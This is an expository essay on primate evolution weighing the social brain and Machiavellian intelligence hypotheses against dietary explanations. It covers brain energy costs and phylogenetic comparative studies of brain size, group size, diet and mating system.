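# The social brain and Machiavellian intelligence hypotheses: whether modelling others repays its cost

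## The hypotheses and what each would have to show

According to the social intelligence hypothesis, the demands of social life selected for cognitive ability in primates and some other animals. It has two main versions. The Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis emphasizes competition, in which an animal gains by deceiving and manipulating its rivals and by forming alliances against them. The social brain hypothesis links the size of the brain or neocortex (the outer layer that makes up 50% to 80% of a primate's brain) to the demands of living in bonded groups, whose members maintain lasting relationships with particular companions.

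Both hypotheses try to explain why large brains evolved despite using so much energy. The human brain makes up about 2% of body weight but uses about 20% of energy intake (Dunbar 1998, *The Social Brain Hypothesis*). If some of that tissue did nothing useful, individuals with slightly less of it would save energy and leave more offspring, and over generations the surplus would disappear. Fish and reptiles do well with small brains. Dunbar therefore rejects the view that large brains evolved merely because a large body or a rich diet could support them. That support is necessary, but a large brain must also help its owner survive or reproduce enough to make up for the energy it uses.

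### From lemurs to the social brain

Until the 1980s most researchers assumed that intelligence evolved for dealing with physical problems such as finding food, remembering safe places and making tools. Byrne (2018), in *Machiavellian Intelligence retrospective*, traces the dissent to Michael Chance and Allan Mead, who suggested in 1953 that the manoeuvring of male baboons around one another might select for intelligence. In 1966 Alison Jolly argued that technical intelligence could hardly have produced the society of the lemurs she studied, because they were highly social yet seemed inept with objects. She proposed that complex social life came first and general intelligence resulted from it.

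In *The social function of intellect*, the psychologist Humphrey (1976) made a similar case and credited Jolly in a postscript. Apes in laboratories solved problems that required inference, but apes in the wild did not seem to need it. The gorillas he watched for two months had plenty of food and few predators. Even termite fishing by chimpanzees seemed to depend on habit and imitation. When Geza Teleki tried it, he found no way to work out in advance which probe to use or where to push it in, and had to learn by trial and error or by copying an experienced chimpanzee. Humphrey reasoned that if habit and imitation were enough for getting food, apes must use their spare reasoning power for something else, and he proposed that they used it to deal with other members of their group. A social animal has to predict partners whose behaviour changes in response to its own. Humphrey compared this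 to chess, where a player looks ahead through branching sequences of moves and replies.

His premise has held up less well than his conclusion. It rested largely on a lack of field reports of apes reasoning through practical problems. Byrne, who did as much as anyone to spread the social hypothesis, later argued that technical skill in obtaining and preparing food is what distinguishes great apes from monkeys, since many monkeys live in larger groups than any ape does.

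Byrne and Andrew Whiten gave the idea its best-known name in 1988, with a collection of papers called *Machiavellian Intelligence*. They were following Frans de Waal, who had used quotations from Machiavelli to explain how chimpanzees choose allies. Tactical deception became the most famous evidence for the idea. In one pattern Byrne describes, a young monkey sees an adult monopolising good food and screams as though under attack. Its high-ranking mother rushes over and drives the adult off, leaving the food free.

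Whiten and Byrne found three separate claims in Humphrey's essay (Hopper, van de Waal and Caldwell, 2018, *Celebrating the Continued Importance of “Machiavellian Intelligence” Thirty Years On*). The first is that animals in complex societies have evolved cognitive adaptations for handling that complexity. The second is that social complexity selects for greater general intelligence, in which case social species should also do better at mazes and puzzles. The third is that it selects for social cognition specifically, in which case success at mazes is irrelevant. Researchers who do not say which claim they are testing can count almost any result as support.

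Hopper and colleagues also call it a misconception that the 1988 hypothesis concerned only competition. Byrne and Whiten meant it to cover grooming, reconciliation after fights and mutual aid as well, on the Machiavellian principle that generosity is wise as long as it benefits the giver. People nonetheless continued to associate the name with competition.

Robin Dunbar made the idea quantitative. *Neocortex size as a constraint on group size in primates* (1992) reported that relative neocortex size correlated with group size but not with ecological variables. Dunbar suggested that the number of neurons in the neocortex limits how much information an animal can process, and therefore how many relationships it can monitor at once. By 1998 he was using the name "social brain hypothesis" and had narrowed the mechanism. He doubted that memory was the limiting factor, because people can put names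 to around 2,000 faces but, by his estimate, live in social groups of about 150. He thought the limit came from the demands of working with information about relationships rather than storing it.

### Competition or cohesion

The two versions differ on where the benefit comes from. In the competitive version, a cleverer animal gets a larger share of the food and matings available within its group. *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* (Dunbar and Shultz, 2017) sets out the group-bonding version in two steps. Animals first live together to deal with an ecological danger, chiefly predators, and living together then creates new problems. Individuals that differ in size or reproductive state need to feed and rest at different times, and herds of hoofed mammals regularly break up for this reason. A monkey that wants to stay with its group must often hold back from what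 it would rather do, and must still find time to groom the companions it depends on. Dunbar describes primate social evolution as a series of limits on group size, which primates overcame by adding more and more demanding solutions, including cognitive ones.

This difference affects whether large brains are worth the energy they use. If animals compete over a fixed supply of food and mates, one animal's gain is another's loss. Larger brains can then spread through a population even though the average animal ends up no better fed and has a brain that needs more energy. In the bonding version, the average animal should benefit because a group that holds together loses fewer members to predators.

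Dunbar and Shultz object that the competitive version does not explain why animals stay in groups where others exploit them. They also point out that a loose herd on good pasture offers plenty of individuals to exploit, yet hoofed animals in such herds have not evolved large brains. Humphrey had an answer to the first point, which was that the young stay because they learn from older animals how to make a living. Byrne's version answers the second because it defines social complexity as requiring that individuals know one another and treat one another differently, a condition that a temporary herd does not meet. The objection does count against any theory that relies on deceit alone, since deceit gives animals no reason to stay.

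### What it means to model another animal

Suppose a low-ranking monkey notices a fig lying near a dominant male, waits until he looks away, and then takes it. Several kinds of mental process could produce this behaviour, and the value of much of the later evidence depends on whether it can distinguish between them.

A monkey that waits for a male to look away before taking a fig may simply have learned that reaching for food while he faces her leads to a chase. This is behaviour reading, which means predicting others from observable cues and past regularities without attributing mental states to them. Modelling others is a broader term for predicting what another individual will do from an internal representation of its habits, preferences or beliefs. A monkey that remembers that this particular male guards figs but ignores leaves is modelling him, even if she has no idea what he thinks.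 Theory of mind is the form of modelling that does attribute mental states. A monkey with a theory of mind could grasp that the male does not know the fig is there. If he had seen the fig fall before he turned his head, a monkey following the learned rule about faces would still take it at leisure, whereas one that understood what he knows should expect him to come back for it.

Depth of reasoning is a separate matter. It is the number of steps of "what she thinks I will do" that an animal works through. At level 0 the monkey works through none and heads straight for the fig. At level 1 she predicts that the male will chase her if he sees her take it, so she waits. At level 2 she also considers that he is predicting her behaviour. He watches her for signs of food, so she avoids looking at the fig. Behaviour alone does not show which level an animal has reached. A monkey could learn by experience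 that staring at food brings dominant monkeys over, and would then behave like a level-2 reasoner without reasoning about expectations.

Byrne thinks that most recorded deception can be explained by learning, without theory of mind. A young monkey that screams for its mother may once have screamed in real fear, found itself alone with some food, and learned from the coincidence. To learn this quickly, it must know a lot about who outranks whom and who will help whom. Storing that knowledge may require a good deal of brain tissue, so evidence against theory of mind in monkeys would not by itself refute the social brain hypothesis.

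### Cooperation with partners who might cheat

Humphrey observed that each member of a complex society gains both from preserving the group and from outmanoeuvring others within it. The standard model of such mixed motives is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or to defect. For example, two monkeys may each choose whether to back the other in fights. A monkey that helps loses 1 unit (of offspring, say), and its partner gains 3. If both help, each gains 2. But whatever its partner does, a monkey is better off by 1 if it refuses. If both refuse for this reason, each gets 0, although both would have preferred the 2.

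Repeated meetings can change the result. Suppose that after each meeting the pair will meet again with probability *w*, and that the partner helps the first time and then copies the other monkey's last move. Helping every time then earns 2/(1 − *w*) on average, while refusing every time earns 3 once and nothing afterwards. Helping is the better policy when *w* exceeds 1/3, the cost of helping divided by its benefit.

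The copying partner is a simple conditional cooperator, an agent that cooperates only with partners it expects to cooperate. It bases that expectation on a single remembered act. A more elaborate model of others might predict a stranger's behaviour from how it has treated third parties, and so avoid the loss of 1 on a first meeting with a cheat. The benefit depends on the population, and is small where nearly all partners cooperate or nearly all cheat, because one policy then works for almost all of them.

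Animals show patterns that resemble conditional cooperation. Old World monkeys groom unrelated individuals who later come to their aid, which Byrne says requires them at least to tell group members apart, remember ranks and alliances, and remember who has helped before. It is harder to establish whether monkeys use such memories to anticipate a partner's next move. In an experiment that Hopper and colleagues describe, Borgeaud and Bshary trained wild vervet monkeys to feed from personal boxes, which the researchers opened by remote control for the right individual. They then placed the boxes of two females close together, sometimes after the subordinate had groomed the dominant and sometimes not. The presence of certain other monkeys affected whether the females approached, but the researchers found no sign that recent grooming did. The vervets may reciprocate grooming in some other way,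 but they did not appear to expect reciprocation at the food boxes.

### When more modelling ability spreads

The general condition is easy to write down. Let *m* be an animal's modelling ability, *B*(*m*) the number of surviving offspring that this ability adds over a lifetime, and *C*(*m*) the number the animal forgoes by building and running it. A heritable variant with slightly more ability spreads only when

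*B*′(*m*) > *C*′(*m*),

where each side is the change produced by a small increase in *m*. The totals do not decide the matter. Modelling might already add two offspring at a cost of half an offspring, and yet if the next increment added 0.1 and cost 0.2, selection would oppose it. A demonstration that social skill is useful therefore falls short of explaining why brains grew larger.

The cost of modelling others has two parts. Capacity cost is the cost of building and maintaining the machinery for modelling, whether or not the animal uses it. Cost per use is the extra cost of one act of modelling once the machinery exists. Time spent socialising also counts as a cost. Humphrey noted that an animal which spends the whole morning socialising must be at least twice as productive in the afternoon. The chimpanzees at Gombe in Tanzania became much less sociable in a year of poor harvest, and he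 guessed that they could not spare the time.

For many foraging problems, the marginal benefit of cleverness soon dwindles. A termite mound doesn't get harder to fish as chimpanzees get better at fishing it, so beyond a certain point a cleverer chimpanzee catches few extra termites. In social problems, *B* also depends on everyone else's ability. A variant slightly cleverer than its rivals wins more contests and spreads, which raises the average until the advantage disappears. The next slight improvement may then bring an advantage again. This is frequency-dependent selection, in which a strategy's success depends on how common it and its rivals are. Humphrey called the process a ratchet and expected it to stop when intelligence became a burden, probably because social disputes took too long to resolve.

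Animals also face evolving opponents outside social life. Dunbar and Shultz (2007), in *Evolution in the Social Brain*, cite Harry Jerison's finding that the brains of carnivores and of their hoofed prey grew in step over evolutionary time, with the prey leading. Competition among conspecifics (members of the same species) differs because the winner's genes enter the population against which its descendants will compete. Even so, this need not lead to escalation. If a subordinate can protect itself with little effort, for example by feeding out of sight, a dominant that models it more closely may gain almost nothing.

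### Five claims and their rivals

For large brains to have repaid their cost through the modelling of others, five things have to be true:

1. Social demands vary between species.
2. Larger brains serve those demands.
3. They do so by modelling others.
4. Animals that model others better leave more offspring.
5. The additional offspring outnumber those lost to the additional cost.

The most familiar evidence in this field, a correlation between group size and brain size, bears only on the first two. Even then, group size has to be a fair measure of social demands, and Dunbar himself called it crude. Some researchers prefer to look at fission-fusion societies, in which groups split and re-form, because their members must keep track of companions they seldom see. Byrne is wary of choosing the measure after seeing the results. Spider monkeys live in such societies and have shown no sign of theory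 of mind, while gorillas usually live in cohesive groups and seem as capable as other great apes. He remarks that one could just as easily argue that understanding other minds is most useful where companions are always present.

The correlation also doesn't show what the extra tissue does. DeCasien, Barton and Higham point out in *Understanding the human brain* that more than half of the neocortex processes visual information in some monkeys and apes. A larger neocortex may therefore reflect better eyesight more than better prediction of companions' behaviour.

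The rival explanations attribute the benefit of a large brain to something other than modelling others. On the dietary account, fruit is more scattered and short-lived than leaves, so fruit-eaters need better memory and perception to find it. Broader ecological accounts add the mental maps needed for a large home range and the skill needed to extract food from shells, bark or mounds. On life-history accounts, long development and heavy maternal investment allow a large brain to grow, though Dunbar and Shultz class these as constraints rather than reasons for having one. On the cultural account, large brains are beneficial because they let animals learn useful techniques from one another.

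Specialists still disagree about how strong the evidence is. Dunbar (2024), in *The social brain hypothesis*, describes the link between group size and neocortex size as extremely robust, whereas DeCasien and colleagues conclude that the evidence no longer clearly favours the social explanation. They add that, whichever correlations hold up, eating fruit gives an animal both a use for a larger brain and the energy to run one. It is much less obvious how a more complicated social life would provide the extra calories.

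## Physiological measurements of what a large brain costs

The adult human brain makes up 2% of the body's weight but uses 20% of its resting metabolism, the energy a body spends while lying still. *The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025) puts this at more than ten times what the brain's weight alone would predict. Writers sometimes give the 20% as a share of everything a person eats, which overstates the brain's share. An adult who burns 1,500 kcal a day at rest might burn 2,400 kcal in all, counting movement and digestion. The brain's 300 kcal is a fifth of the resting figure but an eighth of the total.

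Other animals' brains use a much smaller share of their energy. According to figures collected in *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*, the brain takes 3–4% of resting metabolism in most mammals and about 8% in monkeys and apes. Monkeys, which feature in much of the social brain literature, therefore devote about twice the usual mammalian share to their brains.

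The brain uses a far larger share of the body's energy in children than in adults. Kuzawa, Chugani and colleagues (2014), in *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development*, estimated that it takes 52.5% of resting metabolism in newborn boys and 59.8% in newborn girls. The share then rises to a childhood peak of about 66% in boys and 65% in girls, or between 43% and 44% of the total daily energy requirement in both sexes. Later authors often quote only some of these figures. For example, Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022), in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, give about 52% for infants, which matches only the figure for newborn boys.

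### Where the figures come from

The brain runs almost entirely on glucose and stores very little of it, so researchers can estimate its energy use from the glucose it takes up. The usual method is positron emission tomography (PET). A technician injects a radioactive compound similar to glucose, which brain cells absorb and begin to break down but cannot finish processing. The compound stays in the cells, and the scanner detects where it has gathered. Researchers can also measure blood flow through the brain and compare the glucose in the blood entering and leaving it.

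Kuzawa and colleagues combined existing PET data with brain volumes from MRI scans to estimate how much glucose the whole brain uses at each age. They then converted the body's resting metabolic rate into grams of glucose and divided the brain's glucose use by that figure. The news agency Kazinform reported that the glucose data came from 36 people and the volumes from 402. Because the glucose sample is so small, the gap between newborn boys and girls may be due to chance.

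Children are also difficult to study. *Impact of glucose metabolism on the developing brain* points out that, for ethical reasons, few researchers have given radioactive tracers to healthy children, and most of the available studies involve young patients with epilepsy or suspected brain injury. Cells also do not burn all the glucose they absorb, since they use some of the carbon to build fats and proteins. An older estimate put the brain's share of the body's energy at 87% in newborns and 44% in five-year-olds, falling steadily from birth. The estimates differ on when this share peaks, but they all show that it is much larger in young children than in adults.

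### Costs outside the energy budget

The brain's share of metabolism does not show how the body would otherwise have used the energy. In children, the most likely use is faster growth. Kuzawa and colleagues found that body growth slows as the brain's demand for glucose rises, is slowest at about age four, when that demand peaks, and speeds up as the demand falls. They take this as support for the view that humans grow slowly because their brains need the fuel. The timing fits competition between brain and body for energy, but any other process with the same timing would produce the same pattern. Children might also benefit from staying small for longer while they learn.

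Scans of adult brains don't measure several disadvantages of a large brain. One is slow growth, because a child that matures late has more years in which to die before reproducing. Gavrilets (2015), in *Collective action and the collaborative brain*, adds long parental care, the difficulty of giving birth to babies with large heads, and some mental illnesses that come with a complex brain. *The Maternal Energy Hypothesis of Brain Evolution*, by Martin and Isler, proposes that brain size is limited mainly by the energy a mother can supply up to weaning, the period when much of the brain's growth takes place.

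Energy use matters to selection only through its effect on how many offspring survive, and that effect varies. Needing an extra 30 kcal a day may make no difference to a monkey when ripe fruit is plentiful, but in a famine it could determine whether she keeps producing milk.

### Capacity cost and cost per use

Thinking hard adds little to the energy the brain already uses. Jamadar and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Marcus Raichle, put the increase in glucose use during goal-directed tasks at about 5%. This makes it possible to compare the energy needed to maintain a larger brain with the extra energy needed to use it.

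In an adult who burns 1,500 kcal a day at rest, the brain uses 300. A brain 10% larger, with the same energy use per gram, would need another 30 kcal a day, even without any extra mental effort. The existing brain uses 12.5 kcal an hour, so an hour of thought at 5% above baseline adds about 0.6 kcal. Sixteen hours of uninterrupted mental effort would add 10 kcal, a third of the extra energy the larger brain would need each day. The enlargement would be a greater burden for a child at the peak of brain demand, raising resting metabolism by 6.6%, compared with 2% for the adult.

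The difference is so large because a resting brain is already active. Signalling between neurons accounts for about 70% of grey matter's energy use, and most of it continues whether or not the person is doing a task. During a task, activity rises in the regions required and falls in some others, which offsets part of the increase. Jamadar and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that constant background activity keeps the brain ready to respond, and that a quieter brain would use less energy but be slower to start. An animal also cannot reduce its energy use by shutting its brain down between social encounters. Isler and van Schaik (2014), in *How Humans Evolved Large Brains*, warn that even a temporary cut in the brain's energy supply risks permanent damage.

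The 5% estimate may be too low for predicting another individual, because social cognition and emotion involve more of the brain than simple visual perception does and use more energy. But even if thinking about a rival raised the brain's energy use by 20%, four times that estimate, an hour of it would use only 2.5 kcal more. A person would have to do it for twelve hours a day to match the extra energy the larger brain uses.

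The baseline is a more awkward problem. People resting in a scanner can reflect and imagine the future, and some are presumably thinking about other people. If so, the comparison with rest subtracts part of the energy use it is meant to measure. The estimate also comes from humans, so it may not apply to monkeys. The assumption that every gram of brain tissue uses the same amount of energy is rough too. Jamadar and colleagues report that signalling uses up to 67% more energy in the regions that expanded most during human evolution than in older sensory and motor regions, so 30 kcal may be too low for the tissue that the social brain hypothesis is about. A higher figure would widen the gap between the energy needed to maintain that tissue and the extra energy needed to use it.

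Harder thinking may not use much more energy than easy thinking. In one experiment that Jamadar and colleagues describe, brain metabolism and connectivity changed most when people began the task, and changed only slightly more when it was made harder. The task relied on vision and attention rather than on reasoning about others. If social reasoning works the same way, an animal that already has the necessary brain could work through one more step of "what she thinks I will do" with almost no extra energy.

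Each use of the brain takes energy, and it also takes time from feeding and attention from watching for predators. People also find mental effort unpleasant and avoid it, although it burns few calories. Otto et al. (2026) report that neuroscientists have no agreed explanation for this aversion. If it reflects the value of the other things the brain could be doing, then mental effort may be a good deal more burdensome than 0.6 kcal an hour suggests.

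The more often an animal uses its ability to model others, the less it has to gain each time to make up for the energy the extra brain tissue uses. If the tissue uses 30 kcal a day and helps in ten encounters a day, each encounter has to bring in the equivalent of 3 kcal on average. If it helps only once a week, that encounter has to bring in 210 kcal. An animal that deals with the same companions all day can therefore make up the energy much more easily than one that meets a rival now and then. The tissue may also help the animal find food, in which case the social benefits don't have to make up for all the energy it uses.

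### Paying with a smaller gut

A species that evolves a larger brain must get the energy to run it from somewhere. The best-known proposal for the source is Aiello and Wheeler's *The Expensive-Tissue Hypothesis* (1995). Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, yet in the data they had, mammals with relatively large brains did not have relatively high basal metabolic rates (the energy that a body uses at complete rest). Some other part of the body must therefore have been using less. The liver and the digestive tract use about as much energy per gram as the brain, and the human gut is small for a primate of our size. Replacing a gram of gut with a gram of brain would leave the body's total energy use about the same.

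An animal with a small gut needs food that is easy to digest. On this account, adding meat and other animal products to the human diet made it possible for the gut to shrink and the brain to grow. In *Brains and guts in human evolution*, Aiello called the change in diet a "prime releaser" of brain growth and left open what the "prime movers" were. A smaller gut frees energy, but that alone does not explain why a larger brain evolved, as Dunbar argued about rich diets. The social hypotheses are candidate explanations of how a larger brain was useful.

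The original evidence was a negative correlation between gut mass and brain size in 18 species of monkeys and apes. Navarrete, van Schaik and Isler (2011), in *Energetics and the evolution of human brain size*, used 100 species of mammals, including 23 primates, to test whether mammals with larger brains have smaller guts than others of similar size. They compared animals by their weight without fat, because fat adds a lot of weight while using little energy. Dividing by total weight makes a fat animal appear to have both a small brain and a small gut, which can hide a real trade-off between them. Even with this correction, they found no sign that larger brains went with smaller guts, or with a smaller size of any other organ that uses a lot of energy.

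Their result rules out the gut trade as a general law of mammals. It is weaker evidence about humans, since the sample included none, and a critic in Live Science's *Costs of 'Expensive' Human Brain Still Up For Debate* complained that the hypothesis had always been about human origins. Aiello praised the new data and suggested that the explanation might combine a smaller gut with more body fat and a way of walking that uses less energy. Isler and van Schaik, who co-authored the test, accept that the trade may still hold for humans in comparison with other great apes. They say that testing this would require detailed measurements of great ape bodies, which are scarce.

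In other lineages, reductions in other organs may have offset the energy used by a larger brain. Isler and van Schaik report that birds with relatively large brains have smaller flight muscles, and that primates have less muscle than other mammals. Guppies bred for large brains also developed smaller guts, but wild species may not have made the same trade-off that appeared in a few generations of artificial selection.

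### Paying with more food or fewer offspring

Isler and van Schaik's expensive brain framework treats the trade-off between gut and brain size as one of several ways to supply a larger brain with energy. A species can take in more energy, provided that the increase is reliable, or use less on something else, such as movement, digestion, growth or reproduction. It can also combine these.

The evidence for higher intake has improved since 1995. Isler and van Schaik studied more species, corrected for body mass and shared ancestry, and found that mammals with higher basal metabolic rates do tend to have larger brains. Among primates, differences in metabolic rate account for up to 35% of the variation in relative brain size (brain size compared with the size expected for the animal's body). This removes much of the puzzle that Aiello and Wheeler started from. The correlation does not show which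 came first, because richer food might allow a larger brain and a larger brain might help an animal find richer food.

Pontzer, Brown and colleagues (2016) report the most direct measurements for humans in *Metabolic acceleration and the evolution of human brain size and life history*. They used doubly labelled water, which contains rare forms of hydrogen and oxygen. The hydrogen leaves the body only in water, while the oxygen leaves in both water and carbon dioxide. Researchers can therefore use the difference between the two rates of loss to estimate how much carbon dioxide a person or animal has produced, and from that how much energy it has used over days of ordinary life.

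Pontzer and colleagues compared humans with chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans. After allowing for body size and activity, they found that humans use about 400 kcal a day more than chimpanzees and bonobos, much of it in basal metabolism. This is more than the 300 kcal that the whole brain uses in the example above, so humans did not need to cut other energy use by the full amount their brains need. However, the extra energy also has to support reproduction, which is faster in humans than in other apes. The extra food seems to come from better foraging. DeCasien and colleagues cite evidence that people who live by hunting, gathering or small-scale farming spend about as much energy getting food as other great apes do, but obtain more of it per hour.

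A species that cannot eat more to support a larger brain may have to breed more slowly. Consider an ape that bears an infant every four years for twenty years, five in all. If a larger brain means that each infant takes five years to raise, she needs twenty-five years to have as many. The larger brain can make up for the slower breeding if it keeps her alive for the additional years, or if more of her infants survive. Neither is possible where predators kill most adults however clever they are, which Isler and van Schaik suggest has kept brains small in many small-bodied species. Harsh seasons and a fibrous diet can also keep brains small by preventing any reliable increase in energy intake. Help from fathers, grandmothers or other group members favours larger brains because the mother then has to supply less of the energy herself.

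Species with large brains develop slowly, as this account predicts. But Isler and van Schaik caution that long-lived animals tend to do everything slowly, so slow development may be a by-product of a long life rather than a consequence of growing a large brain.

Isler and van Schaik ask whether nearly all animals would benefit from being cleverer if cleverness were free. If so, species may differ in brain size mainly because some can sustain larger brains than others, which would be a problem for the social hypotheses. Under the condition *B*′(*m*) > *C*′(*m*), two species could gain equally from better modelling but have different brains because *C*′(*m*) differs between them. Lemurs may be an example. They appear to face social problems similar to those of monkeys but have smaller brains, and the family that includes the ring-tailed lemur has an unusually low metabolic rate. If that rate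 limits their brain size, we can infer little from their small brains about how useful it is for a lemur to predict its companions.

### The share due to modelling others

All these measurements are of the whole brain or regions of it, and none isolates the energy used to model others. PET can show how much glucose a patch of cortex absorbs, but not what processing that glucose supported.

The energy used by brain regions that become active in social tasks does not set an upper limit on the energy needed to model others, because social prediction also depends on tissue elsewhere. If those regions made up 10% of the human brain and used energy at the average rate, they would use 30 kcal a day, but modelling others could require more. To predict a rival, a monkey must also recognise his face, follow his gaze and remember their last fight, which requires visual and memory systems that serve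 many other purposes. DeCasien and colleagues report that larger social groups are associated with expanded visual systems in primates active by day and with expanded olfactory systems in nocturnal ones. Some of the tissue that evolved for social life may therefore lie in sensory systems, outside the regions that researchers would label as social.

The 30 kcal estimate could also be far too high. DeCasien and colleagues stress that each brain network contributes to several functions and that each function draws on several networks. The regions that use the most energy are particularly hard to assign to a single function. Jamadar and colleagues describe hubs, densely connected regions that link different networks and use more glucose than the rest. If a hub helps with both social prediction and finding fruit, there is no correct way to divide its energy use between the two.

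The energy that matters for natural selection is the amount an animal would save if it lost only the ability to model others. If the animal also needs the same tissue for foraging, it could save almost nothing. If the brain grew beyond a certain size only because of social life, the animal could save all the energy used by the tissue beyond that size. We cannot tell which is true from maps of brain activity, because they show which regions an animal uses in a social task but not how small those regions could be without that task.

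## Comparisons among primate species

If modelling others is worth the energy that a larger brain uses, primate species with more demanding social lives should tend to have larger brains. Researchers have tested this prediction since the early 1990s and have reached opposite conclusions from largely overlapping data, mostly because they set up the comparison in different ways.

### Fitting a line through species

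A comparative study begins with one average per species for each trait, such as brain volume, body mass, group size and diet. The researcher then fits an equation such as

log(brain) = *a* + *b* log(body) + *c* log(group) + *d* (leaves) + error,

where "leaves" is 1 for species that eat mainly leaves and 0 for all others. A positive *c* means that, among species with the same body mass and diet, those in larger groups have larger brains.

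Grabowski and colleagues found that body mass explained 80% of the variation in brain size across 128 primate species. They estimated the scaling exponent at 0.56, so a species ten times heavier than another should have a brain about 3.6 times as large. Diet and social life can explain only the remaining 20%, so a trait that explains a third of that remainder explains about 7% of the total.

Researchers correct for body mass because part of a large animal's brain serves its large body. Larger animals have more skin to monitor and their nerve signals travel further, and according to *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* both require more neural tissue. The correction depends on the assumed relation between brain and body mass. *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size* reports that this relation is curved, in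 which case researchers who fit a straight line will misjudge which species have large brains for their weight.

Relatedness between species causes a different problem. A sample of ten macaque species with large groups and large brains and ten lemur species with small groups and small brains would show a strong correlation. But the macaques may have inherited both traits from one ancestor, and the lemurs from another, so the sample may contain only one relevant evolutionary change. Phylogenetic regression allows for this by assuming that close relatives tend to fall on the same side of the regression line. The usual version treats deviations from the line as the result of a random walk (Brownian motion), so that two species' deviations are expected to be similar in proportion to the length of their shared history.

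Grabowski and colleagues object that this version treats adaptation as instantaneous. A lineage that turned to leaves one million years ago counts the same as one that did so twenty million years ago, although it has had much less time to change. They instead use an equation in which brain size *y* moves toward the value θ that suits the species' way of life:

d*y* = −α(*y* − θ) d*t* + random change.

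The rate α sets the half-life, ln 2/α, which is the time a lineage needs on average to cover half the distance to θ. With a half-life of 4 million years, a lineage covers on average three quarters of the distance in 8 million years.

The choice of evolutionary model can determine whether a study finds an effect. Grabowski and colleagues found no link between diet and brain size in lemurs, lorises and their relatives when they assumed that brain size evolved as a random walk. When they instead estimated the rate of adaptation from the data, they obtained a half-life of 4.4 million years and an optimal brain size 28% smaller in leaf-eaters.

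### Group size and deception

Dunbar's 1992 regression of neocortex size on group size used averages for 38 primate genera (groups of closely related species). Averaging by genus removes some of the duplication that comes from counting close relatives separately, but most monkey genera are still more closely related to one another than to any lemur.

Dunbar (2025), in the preprint *What relative neocortex size tells us about social evolution*, used brain volumes that nearly all come from a collection published in 1981, which he says is still the largest to separate the neocortex from the rest of the brain. Across 45 data points, neocortex volume accounted for 49% of the variation in group size and whole-brain volume for 47%, so the neocortex was barely the better predictor. Neither figure allows for body size or ancestry.

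In *Neocortex size predicts deception rate in primates* (2004), Richard Byrne and Nadia Corp analysed the records of tactical deception that Byrne and Whiten had gathered. According to *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*, Byrne and Whiten surveyed experts on a wide range of species and included every known record that met their definition. After allowing for how much researchers had studied each species, Byrne and Corp found more deception in species with larger neocortices. Neither group size nor the size of the rest of the brain predicted the rate of deception.

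This evidence about deception bears more directly than group size on the claim that larger brains help animals deal with one another, because deception is a social act and group size only measures how many companions an animal has. It also weakens the idea that group size matters because large groups offer more individuals to exploit. But correcting for how much each species has been studied does not remove the effect of observers' expectations. Someone who already thinks chimpanzees are clever may be readier to call an ambiguous act deceptive. Animals could also have learned most of the recorded tricks without theory of mind.

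Deception also tends to occur in the same species as largely non-social skills. Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, recorded whether each of 129 species showed eleven behaviours, averaged the results by genus, and looked for behaviours that occurred together. Deception, coalitions and the policing of fights fell into the same cluster as tool use, innovation and extracting hidden food. If the same species deceive and use tools, a correlation between deception and neocortex size cannot show that the neocortex evolved to support deception.

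### Diet against sociality

Two larger studies in 2017 shifted attention to food. DeCasien, Williams and Higham compared 144 species in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*. Powell, Isler and Barton compared 99 in *Re-evaluating the link between brain size and behavioural ecology in primates* and found that brain size varied with diet, home range and whether a species was active by day or night. In both studies ecological traits predicted brain size more strongly and consistently than social ones. In *Why big brains?*, a later comparison of primates and carnivores, diet appeared in every best-fitting model for primates, but whole-brain volume was also related to two measures of sociality.

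Researchers can compare so many species because they can estimate brain size from the space inside a skull. In *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, Dunbar (2026) objects that this space is typically 5–10% larger than the brain, and that the skulls and body weights often come from different populations, whose body sizes can differ by up to 50%. Shultz and Dunbar add that DeCasien, Williams and Higham's 2017 diet data disagree with other published data and define their categories inconsistently. These complaints about noise are fair, but noise in brain size should obscure the effects of both diet and group size.

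Grabowski and colleagues collected brain and body sizes for 183 species and had complete data on diet, social life and daily activity for 128. They also allowed for measurement error in the species averages. Their best model contained mating system, group size, and whether a species had the digestive adaptations of a specialised leaf-eater. These traits explain about a third of the variation in brain size that body size does not (31% in the paper's text, 34.9% in its table). The table's figure is consistent with its other entries, which show that adding the traits raised the explained variation from 80% to 87%. That is 7 of the remaining 20 percentage points, or 35%.

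Group size made almost no difference once the model included mating system. Its effect was slightly negative, with a slope of −0.08 in the text and −0.04 in the table, and came entirely from lemurs and their relatives. The text also gives a 2.7% reduction in brain size from doubling group size, over the whole history of primates. That figure follows directly from −0.04, or from −0.08 if the slope is halved first, as the paper seems to do in a similar calculation for lemurs and their relatives.

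Mating system made a much larger difference to brain size. In spatial polygyny, females live apart and one male's range includes several of theirs. In polygynandry, several males and several females live and mate in one group. Among species that are not specialised leaf-eaters, Grabowski and colleagues estimated that a lineage living in polygynandrous groups for the full 73 million years of their family tree would end up with a brain three times as large as that of a lineage that kept to spatial polygyny. No real lineage has lived in polygynandrous groups for that long, and the figure is best read as a difference in the direction and speed of brain evolution.

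One of these changes in mating system took place near the origin of monkeys and apes, after their ancestors split from those of tarsiers. It coincides with one of the two large shifts in relative brain size that Grabowski and colleagues found when they searched the family tree without using social or dietary data. But nearly all monkeys and apes are also active by day, and Shultz and Dunbar place the origin of stable foraging groups at the same time as the switch from nocturnal to daytime activity. Researchers cannot use phylogenetic regression to determine which of several changes in one ancestor led to the larger brain.

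The ranking of the more complex mating systems is also doubtful. According to the text, brains grow fastest in harem polygyny, where one male lives with several females, as long as the species is not a leaf-eater. But in the table for all primates, harem polygyny has the second-lowest of nine values, −4.19, while polygynandry has 3.25. The minus sign may be a misprint, since harem polygyny ranks highest in the table for monkeys and apes alone, but its lead there of 0.88 is smaller than the standard error of 2.37. When Grabowski and colleagues left diet out of the model, the order of the two systems reversed. The data support a difference between solitary and group-living species much better than they support any ranking of the kinds of group.

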